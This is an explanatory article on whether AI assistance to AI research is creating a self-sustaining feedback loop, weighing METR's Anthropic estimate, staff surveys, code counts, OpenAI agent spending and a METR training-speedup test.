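They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Both grew about threefold a year, so the ratio is one. This means research effort must double each time algorithmic efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same pace.

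Capability here is measured on Epoch's Capabilities Index, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

The observed figure seems to be lower. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no measurable benefit in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Anthropic's models then gained 16 points, and its engineers reported working four times as fast, or about 9% faster per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and faster engineering doesn't speed up all the other parts of research equally.

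But the figure is an average, and recent gains were probably larger than early ones. The paper concludes that the feedback isn't strong enough yet but may be strengthening. Two of its authors wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that the calibration is very loose and that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. At 9% per point, each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about 0.56%, which supports a further 0.56% gain, then 0.31% and so on. Including the original 1%, these gains total 2.3%. If the true speed-up for engineers was twofold instead of fourfold, they total 1.4%. Anthropic could therefore be improving its models twice as fast as before and still need growing inputs to maintain that pace.

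The feedback may also weaken as AI systems use up the easier improvements. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which the total cost of training is the sum of two equal parts. If AI cuts the cost of one part to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles. At an elasticity of 0.454, that lengthens the horizon by 37%, after which progress depends on the other part. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples and so far pick mainly the low-hanging fruit.

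### What the laboratories' measurements show

METR's investigation of Anthropic provides the most direct evidence of feedback so far. METR estimated that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. If so, AI's help alone would raise the pace of improvement to about 1.7 times its earlier rate and cut a seven-month doubling time to about four months. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but didn't think these could explain why it lasted.

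This estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR also found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and has done little fully autonomous work so far.

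Staff surveys give much larger numbers. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If their answers are taken literally, that doubling would cross the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. METR treats such polls as very weak evidence, because people answer them quickly and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

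Counts of code are more objective but harder to interpret. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that researchers' output more than doubled if each line is as useful as before. Some of his METR colleagues disagree, and coding agents may well write longer programs for the same job.

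OpenAI's use of AI labour has grown quickly. In July, the company said that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Both figures measure inputs, and a 100-fold increase from a tiny base may have added only modestly to total research effort.

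In a controlled test of research output, METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already optimised heavily. The Decoder reports that each percentage point of earlier improvement had cost roughly $2,500 in human work. Each AI model could spend up to $10,000, enough for about four points at that price, but the models made only small contributions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the remaining improvements were probably harder to find than the earlier ones were on average.
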